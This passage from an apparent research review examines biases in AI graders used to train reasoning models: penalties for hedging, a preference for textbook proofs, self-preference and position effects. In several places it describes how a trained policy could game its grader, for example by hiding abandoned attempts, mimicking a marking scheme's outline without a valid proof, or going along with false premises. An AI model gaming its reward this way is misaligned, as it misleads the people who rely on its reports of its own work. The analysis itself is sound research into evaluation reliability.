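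The same distinction can be used to test graders. Researchers could collect hedged sentences that the policy wrote before training and use an answer key to sort them into those where it is often wrong and those where it is nearly always right. They would then delete only the hedges and have the grader score both versions. A grader that penalizes only empty hedging should raise its score for sentences where the policy is nearly always right. Where the policy is often wrong, it should lower its score for false claims, because they now sound certain. A grader biased against hedges would raise its score in both cases.

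Measuring the effect on the policy requires two training runs from the same starting model, one with the AI grader and one with an answer key. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) provides word lists for counting hedges and boosters, with a rule that skips negated uses such as "not clearly". Word counts don't measure how sure a whole sentence sounds, so researchers could add the method from *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025), in which a language model reads a sentence and estimates, from 0 to 100, how likely the writer thinks it is to be true. Comparing those estimates with accuracy before and after each run would show how calibration changed. If hedges disappear under the AI grader and unhedged claims stay as accurate as before, the grader has mostly removed hedges that carried no information. If unhedged claims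 lose accuracy, and lose more than in the answer-key run, the grader has trained the policy to drop hedges that marked real uncertainty.

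## Preference for conventional derivations

A derivation is conventional if it resembles the reference solution, the usual textbook route or the marking scheme (a rubric for a proof). A grader is biased towards conventional derivations if it takes points off a complete and correct proof for following another route.

A grader's preference for conventional derivations is easy to confuse with a fair demand for rigour. A solver who cites a famous theorem can leave out its proof, but one who invents a lemma has to prove it, so unusual proofs often need more explanation. A grader can fairly deduct points for an unproved lemma, but not for skipping a step that the chosen method doesn't need.

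### One problem with two solutions

*QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) includes a counting problem and the marking scheme that Gemini 3 Pro wrote for it. The task is to count the pairs of up-right paths, A from (0, 0) to (4, 4) and B from (2, 0) to (6, 4), that share no point. Each step of an up-right path goes one unit right or one unit up.

The standard solution counts all pairs of paths and subtracts the pairs that meet. Each path has eight steps, four of them upward, so there are 70 choices for each path and 70 × 70 = 4,900 pairs. If two paths meet, the solver swaps the parts after their first common point. This gives a path from (0, 0) to (6, 4) and a path from (2, 0) to (4, 4). Any two paths with these endpoints must meet, so the solver can always reverse the swap. There are 210 × 15 = 3,150 such pairs, and the answer is 4,900 − 3,150 = 1,750.

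An unusual solution counts the pairs directly. The heights of its four rightward steps determine a path. Call them a₁ ≤ a₂ ≤ a₃ ≤ a₄ for A and b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ b₃ ≤ b₄ for B, all between 0 and 4. The paths avoid each other exactly when

b₁ < a₂, b₂ < a₃ and b₃ < a₄,

with one condition for each of the three columns that both paths pass through. The middle condition allows ten combinations of b₂ and a₃. For each one, the solver counts the ways to choose the earlier heights and the ways to choose the later heights, and multiplies the two numbers. With b₂ = 1 and a₃ = 3, for example, there are 16 ways on each side, which makes 256 pairs of paths. The ten products add up to 1,750.

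The table shows the points each solution earns if the grader applies the scheme literally.

| Checkpoint | Points | Swapping solution | Height-counting solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts all 4,900 pairs | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Swaps the ends of paths that meet | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Identifies the new endpoints | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Justifies the subtraction | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Counts the 3,150 swapped pairs | 1 | 1 | 0 |
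| Gives the answer 1,750 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 7 | 1 |

The height-counting solution is complete and correct, but it gets one point out of seven. A response that wrote only 70² − 210 × 15 = 1,750, with no explanation, would get 5 or 6, because the scheme takes off one point for a missing justification and a grader might also withhold the point for justifying the subtraction.

In training, the literal reading would teach the policy to avoid the unusual method. Suppose a GRPO group contains six swapping solutions with 7 points and two height-counting solutions with 1 point. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the size of the gap, so the update would discourage the height-counting solutions as strongly as if they had scored 0.

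A grader that looked for equivalent steps could give both solutions full marks. Whether real graders do this depends on the marking scheme, the instructions and the model.

### Schemes that follow the official solution

QED-Nano's marking schemes follow a framework that Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues described in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025). They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write each scheme from a competition problem and its official solution, and told it to treat that solution as fully correct and authoritative. Two experts rated 36 schemes on a scale from 0 to 3, and both gave 35 of them at least a 2.

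The experts also noticed that partial credit typically followed the steps of the official solution. On one olympiad problem, the AI-written scheme gave points for those steps, while the human-written scheme gave points for the strength of the bound a student proved, by any method. A student who proved a weaker bound in an unusual way could therefore get partial credit under the human-written scheme but none under the AI-written one.

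The prompt calls for parallel lists of checkpoints when a problem has several legitimate approaches. One of the geometry schemes in *QED-Nano* has two such lists, but the scheme for the path problem has only one.

### Penalties for abandoned attempts

To test graders, Ma and colleagues collected 435 proofs by three AI models for 145 competition problems. Experts scored each proof from 0 to 7, with instructions to credit valid approaches that differed from the marking scheme. The best grader, ProofGrader, gives OpenAI's o3 model the official solution and the marking scheme, and takes the median score from five runs. Its scores differed from the experts' by 0.93 points on average, and were too high about as often as too low.

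The researchers then read 50 proofs on which at least two of the five runs had missed the expert score by two points or more. In some of these, the solver had abandoned one approach and started again with a valid proof. Experts graded only the final argument, but ProofGrader also counted the errors in the first attempt and gave scores near zero. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 wrote incorrect equations and a false claim about larger values of a variable, then restarted and solved the problem correctly. The study gives examples of this grading error but no rate, so it could be rare.

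Some deduction might be fair, because a reader has to work out which argument the solver endorses. The prompt for writing grading schemes suggests a cap of 5 out of 7 when a student's proofs contradict each other, and otherwise requires the grader to mark only the best one. Neither rule would justify a score near zero.

A policy trained with such a grader could raise its reward by hiding its exploration. If the grader reads only the final proof, the policy can make its false starts in the reasoning trace and then submit a clean write-up, as mathematicians do, which would be better for most readers. If the grader also reads the trace, training would discourage the policy from showing whole failed approaches, as well as self-corrections.

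Graders can also give undeserved credit to proofs that resemble the marking scheme. Some of the same 50 proofs had sections and lemmas that closely mirrored the scheme and received high scores, although their central claim was false. A policy could therefore gain by copying the expected outline even when it can't fill it in. If graders are also less reliable in giving full credit to valid unusual proofs, both errors push the policy towards the expected route.

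All of this evidence concerns the grader. Ma and colleagues had not trained a policy with ProofGrader, but they did use it to pick the best of 16 proofs for each of 29 problems. The chosen proofs averaged 4.14 points, compared with 4.62 for the proofs that experts scored highest, so the grader's errors were evidently not frequent enough to ruin selection. This result is only mildly reassuring, because training would push a policy much harder toward text that the grader overrates than picking from 16 proofs does.

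### Strict graders on university proofs

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI graders on more than 1,300 proofs that five models wrote for 272 university-level problems in ten subjects, from analysis to graph theory. The 48 human experts were told to give full credit to any logically complete proof, even if it differed from the reference.

DeepSeek-V3, the harshest grader, rejected 12.3% of the proofs that experts had passed. Gonzalez and colleagues interpret this as a failure to recognize valid proofs outside the standard templates, but the figure alone can't establish that, because it includes proofs rejected for other reasons. In complex analysis, for instance, DeepSeek-V3 scored proofs 0.14 points below the experts on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers attribute this gap to routine calculations, where specialists accept unwritten steps and AI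 graders don't. If so, the grader was demanding too much detail in conventional proofs. Despite its harshness, DeepSeek-V3 also passed 39.6% of the proofs that experts had failed.

### Missing premises

Sometimes a grader accepts a step because it can guess what the solver meant. *LogicGraph*, by Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), contains 900 computer-generated logic puzzles, each with 2 to 19 valid derivations. In one puzzle, a model concluded that something was "controlled" because it was operational and had dispensers. The puzzle included a rule linking those facts to the conclusion, but the model didn't cite it. A symbolic prover, which checks formal logic mechanically, rejected the step, but the AI graders accepted it, apparently because they supplied the missing rule themselves.

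Whether this counts as a grading error depends on the standard. The rule was part of the puzzle, so the conclusion was true, and a human reader might also have accepted the omission. In an ordinary proof, however, the missing step may be false, and a grader that fills it in would miss the error.

The same puzzle also produced the opposite error. One solution correctly combined three statements in a single step:

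- There is a research team or a medicinal plant.
- If there is a research team, there is no infection.
- If there is a medicinal plant, there is no infection.

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp marked the step "It follows that there is no infection" as invalid when it graded the solution directly. When the same model only translated the step into formal logic, a prover confirmed it.

These are single cases, but such mistakes seem to be common. Across whole proofs, three AI graders agreed with human annotators between 71% and 84% of the time, even with a reference solution. Combining a language model with the prover raised agreement to 95%. The annotators were four of the study's authors.

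If the grader fills gaps, a policy loses no reward by leaving out a premise, but it might get the premise wrong if it writes it down. The policy could then learn to write proofs that sound complete to a reader who already knows the argument. *LogicGraph* doesn't show a policy learning this, because the puzzles tested only graders. ProofGrader would sometimes discourage such omissions, since it marked down some proofs for leaving out trivial steps.

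### Statements that are false

Some problems contain a mistake that the solver should point out. Suppose a problem asks for a proof that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n. The claim is false, because n = 40 gives 41 × 41. A marking scheme based on a faulty official proof would award points only for the steps of that proof, so a solver who presented the counterexample would earn none. A policy trained on such scores would learn to accept the false premise and write something that looks like a proof.

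This prediction is based on how the schemes are written, and a good grader might avoid the error. The flexible grading prompt that Ma and colleagues use ranks mathematical validity above the marking scheme, so a grader that followed it should reward the counterexample. *QEDBENCH* gives some reason to doubt that AI graders would do this. Experts took points off for false premises and missing assumptions, while AI graders often gave partial credit for persuasive structure or for doing what the prompt asked. A solver who refuses to prove a false statement may lose that credit.

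Developers can also remove faulty problems before training. Qu and colleagues had a small model, GPT-5-Nano, discard problems whose solutions suggested that the statement was ambiguous or wrong. This keeps the policy from being penalized for correctly objecting to a problem, but also gives it little practice in objecting.

### Instructions to accept other solutions

One reply to these concerns is that developers can instruct the grader to accept other derivations. The flexible prompt tells the grader to treat the reference solution as sufficient but not the only acceptable one ("sufficiency, not exclusivity"). The grader must not take off points for different lemmas or a different order of steps, unless the problem rules them out, and must match valid alternative steps to equivalent checkpoints. A grader that followed this prompt would give the height-counting solution to the path problem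 7 points.

Ma and colleagues compared this prompt with a strict one that requires the grader to follow the scheme and penalize deviations. The table shows the average distance from the expert score (lower is better) and a measure of how well the grader ranked proofs of the same problem (higher is better).

| Grader | Error, flexible | Error, strict | Ranking, flexible | Ranking, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
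| o3 | 0.964 | 1.095 | 0.502 | 0.457 |
| o4-mini | 1.367 | 1.266 | 0.476 | 0.443 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.342 | 1.231 | 0.529 | 0.475 |

The strongest grader, o3, did better with the flexible prompt. The other two tended to give too much credit, so strict instructions brought their scores closer to the experts'. But the strict prompt made all three graders worse at ranking proofs, which matters because GRPO learns from differences between responses to the same problem. With only three proofs per problem, small differences in ranking are uncertain.

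The grader still depended on its marking scheme when it used the flexible prompt. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a newly generated scheme for each problem, its error rose from 0.964 to 1.156, or to 1.196 with schemes that o3 had written. Replacing one reasonable scheme with another should matter less if the scheme is only a guide. Part of the increase may have arisen because the experts used the original schemes to set the correct scores. With the flexible prompt, ProofGrader still gave near-zero scores to some valid proofs that came after an abandoned attempt.

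Another test suggests that graders may not respond much to written standards. Gonzalez and colleagues had GPT-5.2 Pro grade with two rubrics, one that accepted any sound argument at an expert level and one that penalized advanced theorems the solver had not derived. Human scores were based on the first rubric, so a grader that enforced the second should have agreed with them noticeably less. The correlation with human scores fell only from 0.69 to 0.67. An instruction to be more open to unusual proofs might have just as little effect, although this experiment tested only a stricter instruction.

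These comparisons average over all proofs, most of which are either flawed or fairly conventional. A direct test would take problems that each have two proofs experts consider complete, one close to the reference and one far from it, and measure the difference in score under each prompt. None of the three grader studies reports that comparison.

### A policy trained with a proof grader

QED-Nano, a 4-billion-parameter model, learned to write olympiad proofs in two main stages. It first imitated proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, which Shao and colleagues trained with an AI verifier. Then Qu and colleagues trained QED-Nano with GRPO, using 16 rollouts per problem and scores from GPT-OSS-20B.

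They chose the strict prompt for this grader because it worked best on 438 human-graded solutions. With each problem's average subtracted, its scores were off by 1.21 points, compared with 1.43 for the flexible prompt. Adding a reference solution to the marking scheme gave slightly worse results in a similar test, so they left it out. The strict prompt is inconsistent because it keeps the instruction to credit valid alternative methods but automatically penalizes a proof that omits a step in the scheme. These instructions would lead to opposite scores for the height-counting solution.

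Gemini 3 Pro, which did not assign the training rewards, graded the finished model. The table gives scores in percent on two sets of proof problems and one set of problems with checkable final answers.

| Model | ProofBench | IMO-ProofBench | Final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.5 | 20.4 | 55.8 |
| After imitation | 33.3 | 39.5 | 57.5 |
| After reinforcement learning | 44.9 | 40.0 | 67.5 |

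Reinforcement learning raised the score on ProofBench, whose marking schemes have the same format as those used in training, but barely changed it on the other proof benchmark. The policy may have partly learned to satisfy that type of scheme. Better reasoning must explain some of the gain, though, because final-answer accuracy, which doesn't depend on a grader's preferences about proofs, also rose by ten points.

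An experienced member of the team also read a sample of the proofs. The untrained model often made obvious errors such as circular arguments, while QED-Nano's proofs were well structured, explicit and easy to follow. The reader found no clear sign that the model was exploiting the Gemini grader and agreed with most of the grader's scores. The largest disagreement was over a long calculation for a 2025 olympiad problem, produced by a version of QED-Nano that drafts and revises several proofs. The reader judged the calculation incorrect because of an algebraic error and several gaps.

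The comparison of styles leaves out the model as it was after imitation but before reinforcement learning, so the grader may not be responsible for the change. QED-Nano could have learned its clear structure from DeepSeekMath-V2, whose own style may reflect the verifier that trained it. The study also doesn't report how many attempts were abandoned, or how many proofs followed the reference route, before and after reinforcement learning.

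QED-Nano strongly favours heavy computation in geometry. This was the clearest habit the reader found, and it doesn't fit a simple preference for textbook proofs. The published example of a geometry marking scheme awards its points for arguments about angles and circles. Qu and colleagues say that most language models share this reliance on computation, and they suspect that current reinforcement learning encourages it. A grader may favour computation because each line can be checked, or the model may succeed more often that way. If a strict marking scheme did push QED-Nano towards the expected geometric arguments, it wasn't enough to overcome the habit.

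## Self-preference and position effects

Self-preference is a grader's tendency to score its own text, or text from its own model family, above comparable text from elsewhere. The term covers three things. A grader may recognize its own text and favour it for that reason. It may favour any text to which it assigns a high probability, which usually includes its own. Or its answers may be better, in which case the preference is not a bias.

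### Controls for deserved preference

As a control, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared graders' choices with those of people who had picked the better of two replies in a conversation. When people preferred GPT-4's reply, GPT-4 agreed with them 94.5% of the time. When they preferred the other model's reply, it agreed only 42.5% of the time. The study measures self-preference by this gap, which was 52 points for GPT-4 and close to zero for five of the seven other graders.

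*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used three strong models as referees instead of people. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct underrated its own answers, giving them a win rate of 52.3% against those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, while the referees gave them 54.5%. Llama gave them only 50.0%, so comparing the two models' grades alone would have suggested that Qwen favoured itself. Smaller Qwen models overrated their own answers, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct by 41.7 points and the 14-billion-parameter version by 2.1.

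The small model's large self-preference figure may only show that it can't grade. If its answers deserved to win 8% of comparisons, a grader guessing at random would still pick them 50% of the time, and so would seem to favour them by 42 percentage points.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, measured self-preference against a control. They took cases in which the grader's own answer was wrong or inferior and measured the probability that the grader chose it over a better one. They then replaced the grader's answer with another model's equally poor answer and measured again. They counted only the extra probability of choosing the grader's own answer as self-preference.

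| Grader and task | Probability of choosing its own poor answer | Excess over another model's poor answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, general instructions | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5 14B, general instructions | 24.9% | +9.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, general instructions | 22.3% | +11.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, mathematics | 30.6% | −5.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, mathematics | 54.1% | +20.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, multiple-choice knowledge | 65.4% | +23.3 |

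Across 37,448 comparisons, about 90% of the apparent self-preference disappeared, and the ranking of graders changed. No self-preference remained in the smallest Qwen model, but about half remained in the 32-billion-parameter model. Some of the large figures are based on few cases because strong models make few mistakes. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, had only 20 wrong answers in the mathematics set.

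*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured self-preference on open-ended tasks using answers of equal quality. Two referee models scored 20 other models' answers to 100 prompts, and two answers counted as equal if their scores were within 0.25 points on a 10-point scale. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equal ones from other models, once in each order. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model chose its own answer both times, minus the share in which it chose a designated answer both times when other models had written both answers.

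LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74.1% of the time, against a baseline of 43.4%, for a score of +0.307. At the other end of the range, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.229. Eight graders favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear difference. A positive score doesn't establish that a grader recognises its own answers, because a grader that favours long answers and also writes them would score above zero too.

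Two later studies found even less self-preference. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested ten graders, whose raw scores for their own text ranged from 1.09 points above their scores for other text (Kimi K2.6) to 0.90 below (Qwen3.6-35B-A3B). The apparent self-preference disappeared once the study controlled for the quality of the text and the severity of the grader. Labels that named the text as the grader's own or another model's did shift scores, but that effect comes from a cue in the prompt rather than from the writing. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) also detected no preference among graders for their own text.

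### Self-preference when a program can check the answer

Tasks with checkable answers are the clearest test of whether a grader's preference is deserved. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* describes a 2025 study by Chen, Wei and colleagues in which most of strong graders' self-preference on such tasks was warranted, because their answers were right.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) measured only undeserved passes, by counting how often a grader passed criteria that a program had marked as failed. A grader that wrongly passes 15% of the failed criteria in its own answers and 10% in those of unrelated models has a self-preference ratio of 1.5, where 1 means no self-preference.

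On IFEval, a set of instructions such as "no commas", eleven of twelve graders had ratios above 1, but only two of these were statistically significant. The differences were larger on LiveCodeBench, where the criteria are unit tests for code. Gemma 3 12B had a ratio of 0.97, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 1.78, GPT-oss-120B had 5.97 and GPT-5 had 20.15. GPT-5's verdicts were right 97% of the time overall, so it probably passed very little failing code from unrelated models, which would make the denominator of its ratio small and the ratio large.

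Misunderstanding the problem could also produce these ratios. A model that misreads a problem when writing code may misread it the same way when grading that code. It would then pass its own error even if it neither recognized its own text nor favored its own style.

HealthBench's criteria are more subjective, and a majority of five models served as the reference. Ratios there ranged from 0.71 for Llama 4 Maverick to 1.54 for GPT-5. GPT-5 overestimated its own score by about 4 points relative to a group of graders. On IFEval, Pombal and colleagues also found that self-preference was much stronger when graders compared two answers than when they checked criteria or gave a single score. Comparing answers may make it easier for graders to recognize their own text.

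### The familiarity account

Wataoka and colleagues first proposed the familiarity account in 2024. It attributes self-preference to perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is for a given model. If the model gives each token a probability of 50%, the text's perplexity is 2, and at 25% it is 4. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model.

Wataoka and colleagues sorted pairs of replies by their difference in perplexity and counted how often each grader chose a given reply. Most graders favoured the low-perplexity reply more strongly than people did. At equal perplexity, most chose their own replies about as often as other models' replies, which suggests that authorship added little. But the researchers couldn't run this test on GPT-4, which had shown the strongest self-preference, because it doesn't provide the necessary probabilities.

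*Who Judges Matters* (2026) later tested this account on graders' preference for text from their own model family, excluding text they had written themselves. The researchers recorded how probable each response was for the grader and checked how the family preference changed when they added this probability to their statistical model. Even a large change wouldn't show that probability causes the preference, because more probable text may also be better in ways the statistical model doesn't capture.

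*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) tested graders on answers in different languages. The correlation between a grader's preference and the difference in perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, and graders still preferred English to Chinese when perplexity was equal.

Style seems to account for much of self-preference. When Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in the same "attractive" style, Llama-3.1-8B's self-preference fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. Rewriting makes text both less familiar and harder for the grader to recognize as its own, so the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. The evidence for self-recognition is mixed. Pombal and colleagues found a link between self-preference and a grader's ability to identify its own outputs, but an earlier study by Davidson and colleagues found no consistent self-recognition across ten models.

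### What each kind predicts for a trained policy

Most of these studies compare text from different models, but every rollout in a GRPO group comes from the same policy. If the grader recognizes all of them as its own, they all get the same bonus, which cancels out within the group. If the grader comes from another family, none of them gets the bonus at first. Recognition would therefore matter only if some rollouts looked more like the grader's text than others.

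Familiarity varies from rollout to rollout, so it can steer training. Suppose the grader adds b · log g(y | x) to the quality score q, where g(y | x) is the probability that the grader itself would write response y. In the reweighting formula, the bonus becomes a factor:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(q / β) · g(y | x)^(b/β)

If the grader is the same model as the untrained policy, g equals π₀, and after training the probabilities of two equally good responses are proportional to π₀^(1 + b/β). If b equals β, a derivation that was twice as common as a second, equally good one becomes four times as common. If the grader instead comes from another model family and would write the second derivation twice as often as the first, the same bonus makes the two equally common. So a same-model grader strengthens the policy's existing habits and somewhat reduces variety, while a grader from another family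 pulls the policy towards its own habits.

If a grader prefers outputs from its own model family because they are better, training on that preference would raise accuracy, and an answer key would confirm the gain regardless of the grader's family. If the preference comes from shared blind spots, the grader would leave the mistakes it shares with the policy uncorrected, and a grader from another family would be more likely to catch them.

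### Policies trained by graders of different families

The closest controlled experiment is in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026). The researchers used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B to write lists of invented syllables or numbers. The reward was the log-probability the grader assigned to each list. The grader was the policy's own starting model, prompted or fine-tuned to favor a particular animal. A paired run started from the same weights but used a grader that favored a different animal. The researchers then tested whether the two trained policies differed in their preference between the animals.

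The difference matched the graders' preferences in 18 of 46 valid settings, although the lists never named an animal. The effects were small, typically a few percent in the relative odds of the two names. The researchers detected no transfer in any setting with a grader from the other family. Larger graders of 8 billion parameters also produced none in 16 further tests, even though some were from the policy's own family, so sharing a family wasn't enough for this kind of transfer.

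The animal is a planted trait, but the rest of the reward is a more direct test of the familiarity formula. The same-model grader's score correlated at 0.98 to 1.00 with the policy's own probability for the text, and training sharpened the policy towards its most typical outputs, as the formula predicts when g equals π₀. But the experiment used probability itself as the reward, so it can't show how much an ordinary grader rewards familiar text. It also can't show any effect on reasoning style, because the lists contained no reasoning.

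Studies of more realistic training runs have not measured style. *DRT* (2026), a study of reasoning about images and video, compared policies trained with graders from different families and found that final accuracy hardly depended on the grader's family. The other graders' rewards correlated with those of a Qwen grader at 0.937 to 0.948, and the advantages at 0.884 to 0.903. All the graders used the same rubric and reference traces, which left less room for individual preferences. The study reports accuracy and token counts, but not wording or choice of method.

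*Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) used a Qwen grader to train a Qwen policy for caregiving conversations. Because the policy might adopt phrases, sentence lengths or hedging styles that suit the Qwen family, the paper also had DeepSeek-V3.2 score the final policy and measured how well the two graders agreed. This comparison can reveal text that only Qwen rates highly, but not how the policy would have written after training with DeepSeek. It would also miss any preference that both families share, and panels of held-out graders from several families are limited in the same way.

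No published experiment seems to compare the reasoning styles that result from training the same starting policy with same-family and other-family graders. Researchers could easily check the familiarity prediction in such an experiment by calculating the probability each family's base model assigns to the policy's traces before and after training.

### Position effects in paired comparisons

When a grader compares two responses, a position effect is an advantage that a response gets from coming first or second. Suppose response A is better than response B by d, and coming first is worth δ. Both are in log-odds, where 0 means a 50% chance of winning and 2 means 88%. The logistic function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) converts log-odds to a probability. A wins with probability σ(d + δ) when it comes first and σ(d − δ) when it comes second. This is the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons with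 an added term for order, an extension that *DIAL* (2026) traces back to 1977. Over both orders, A's win rate is

w(d) = ½ · [σ(d + δ) + σ(d − δ)]

The table shows the result for δ = 2.

| Quality difference d | A comes first | A comes second | Average | No position effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 12% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 92% | 18% | 55% | 62% |
| 1 | 95% | 27% | 61% | 73% |
| 2 | 98% | 50% | 74% | 88% |

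Equally good responses tie whatever the size of the position effect δ, and the better response always has the higher average win rate. The position effect only flattens the curve of win rate against the quality difference d. The slope at d = 0 is σ(δ) · (1 − σ(δ)), which is about 0.105 for δ = 2 and 0.25 with no position effect, so at δ = 2 a small difference in quality changes the win rate less than half as much as it would with no position effect.

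If the win rates were exact, GRPO's division by the standard deviation would largely undo this flattening. But a trainer estimates them from a few verdicts, and the random error doesn't shrink along with the signal. Assuming each verdict is an independent draw with these probabilities, detecting a small quality difference takes about 2.4 times as many comparisons as it would without the position effect if the trainer runs every pair in both orders, and about 5.7 times as many if it picks an order at random for each comparison. This makes learning slower and noisier but doesn't favor any style.

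Balancing the order doesn't remove other biases. Chen and colleagues model self-preference as an amount b added to the quality difference d. Since b applies in both orders, the average becomes w(d + b), and the favoured response still wins too often.

### When the order can favour a style

A fixed order doesn't change how rollouts rank if a trainer compares each one with the same reference answer and always puts the rollout first, because every rollout gets the same position bias δ. But the differences between good rollouts' win rates shrink as those rates approach 100%.

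Presenting answers in a fixed order does harm when position correlates with style. Suppose a developer collects training data for a reward model by always putting a new model's answers before an old model's, and the new model uses more bullet points. A grader that favours the first position would make bullet points look better, and the reward model would learn to reward them. DeepSeek-R1's developers avoided this by shuffling the order over repeated queries.

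The advantage of coming first may also depend on the text. Suppose a long answer gains 3 log-odds from coming first and an equally good short answer gains only 1. The long answer then wins with probability σ(3) when it comes first and σ(−1) when it comes second, an average of 61%. A position effect of 2 for both answers plus a length bias of 1 gives the same probabilities, so showing the grader both orders does not remove the length bias.

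It isn't clear whether graders do this. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that position effects depend on the task and are strongest when the two responses are close in quality. If δ depends only on how close the responses are, it is the same for both and favours neither. It would still weaken the signal most in nearly tied groups, where GRPO is already sensitive to small errors.

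### Measured position effects

Norman and colleagues showed graders each MT-Bench pair in both orders and measured how far the first answer's win rate was from 50%. The deviation was 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 points for Qwen 3 8B. Reasoning and frontier models generally had smaller deviations than small, cheap ones. A grader with an overall deviation near zero can still favor the first answer on some questions and the second on others.

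The direction of the position effect can change even for one grader. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini gave most of its votes to the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries of news articles, the same model leaned towards the second position. The order seemed to influence its verdicts in 329 cases, and in 273 of these it chose whichever summary came second both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 794 of 908 such cases and chose whichever came first both times in only one. *BayesJudge* estimated the order effect at −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5, with negative numbers favouring the second position. If these are in log-odds, Haiku's effect is stronger than the one in the table.

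The baseline that Yang and colleagues used for self-preference also roughly measures position effects on equally good answers. A grader that always gave the same verdict, regardless of order, would choose a designated answer in both orders for half of the pairs. LongCat-Flash-Chat did so for 43.4% of pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 42.2%, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for only 0.7%. Unless many of Llama's replies were invalid, the order decided nearly all of its verdicts.

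### Reasoning before the verdict

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested whether a grader resists such effects better when it reasons before its verdict. They ran Qwen 3 4B with its reasoning mode on and off, using 1,000 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark with known better answers. For each bias they changed the prompt or the response and measured how consistent the verdicts stayed:

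| Change | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the order of the answers | 83.4% | 91.3% |
| Claim that 90% of people prefer one answer | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| Name the author as Qwen3, ChatGPT or a human expert | 91.2% | 93.2% |
| State the author's demographic group | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| Add an irrelevant sentence about the author | 89.2% | 93.8% |
| Make the worse answer longer | 73.9% | 83.5% |

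Reasoning helped on average in every test, although the length test remained the hardest. On the most difficult chat questions, consistency under the author labels fell from 85.7% to 83.7%.

Part of the gain may come from better judgment of quality. In the formula, if a grader always picks the likelier winner, swapping the order of the answers changes its verdict only when the quality difference is smaller than δ. Reasoning raised the grader's accuracy on the benchmark's reasoning problems from 77.1% to 96.1%, so it probably made the differences between answers clearer, which would reduce flips even with the same δ. Reasoning might help less during training than on this benchmark, because a group of nearly equal rollouts has little difference to detect.

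The author labels don't measure a grader's bias toward its own writing, and reasoning doesn't reliably reduce that bias. When Roytburg and colleagues had graders reason step by step, self-preference fell in some settings and rose in others, particularly for Qwen models. Chen and colleagues compared three models built on Qwen2.5-32B. The ordinary version overrated its own answers by 2.6 points. Of the two reasoning versions, QwQ-32B overrated its own answers by 0.6 points, and a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs did so by 4.8.

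## Loss of variety in reasoning

Homogenization is a loss of variety in what a model writes. A grader can cause it by consistently rewarding the same kind of reasoning. Training can also cause it when the reward is unbiased, so homogenization alone doesn't prove that the grader was biased.

### Three kinds of homogenization

Training can reduce the variety among a policy's responses to a single prompt. For example, a policy might use coordinates in half of its attempts at a geometry problem and angles in the other half before training, then use coordinates every time afterward.

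A policy can also settle on one template across prompts. It might open every proof with the same headings, or use heavy computation for every geometry problem, as QED-Nano tends to do. Finally, different models can converge on one style, so a user who switches models gets much the same text. Each kind of loss can occur without the others. For example, a policy that always solves one problem by induction and another by contradiction has no variety within a prompt but keeps some across prompts.

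Most evidence on convergence between models comes from open-ended requests, such as "write a metaphor about time". In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models answer 100 such requests 50 times each. They turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the embeddings on a scale where identical answers score 1. For each pair of models, the average similarity between their answers was between 0.71 and 0.82. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases.

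These numbers look less alarming beside a stricter baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that any two answers to the same prompt share a topic and often a format. Even among pairs that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% had a similarity above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) adds a comparison with people and finds that most pairs of models are more alike than pairs of people are, although some of its comparisons use only about three human authors. None of the three studies establishes why the models are alike, since they may share training data as well as graders. Similarity in tasks such as writing a metaphor also may not carry over to reasoning problems.

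### Wording and approach

Two solutions can look different and still use the same method. Here are five ways to find the smallest value of x² − 6x + 11:

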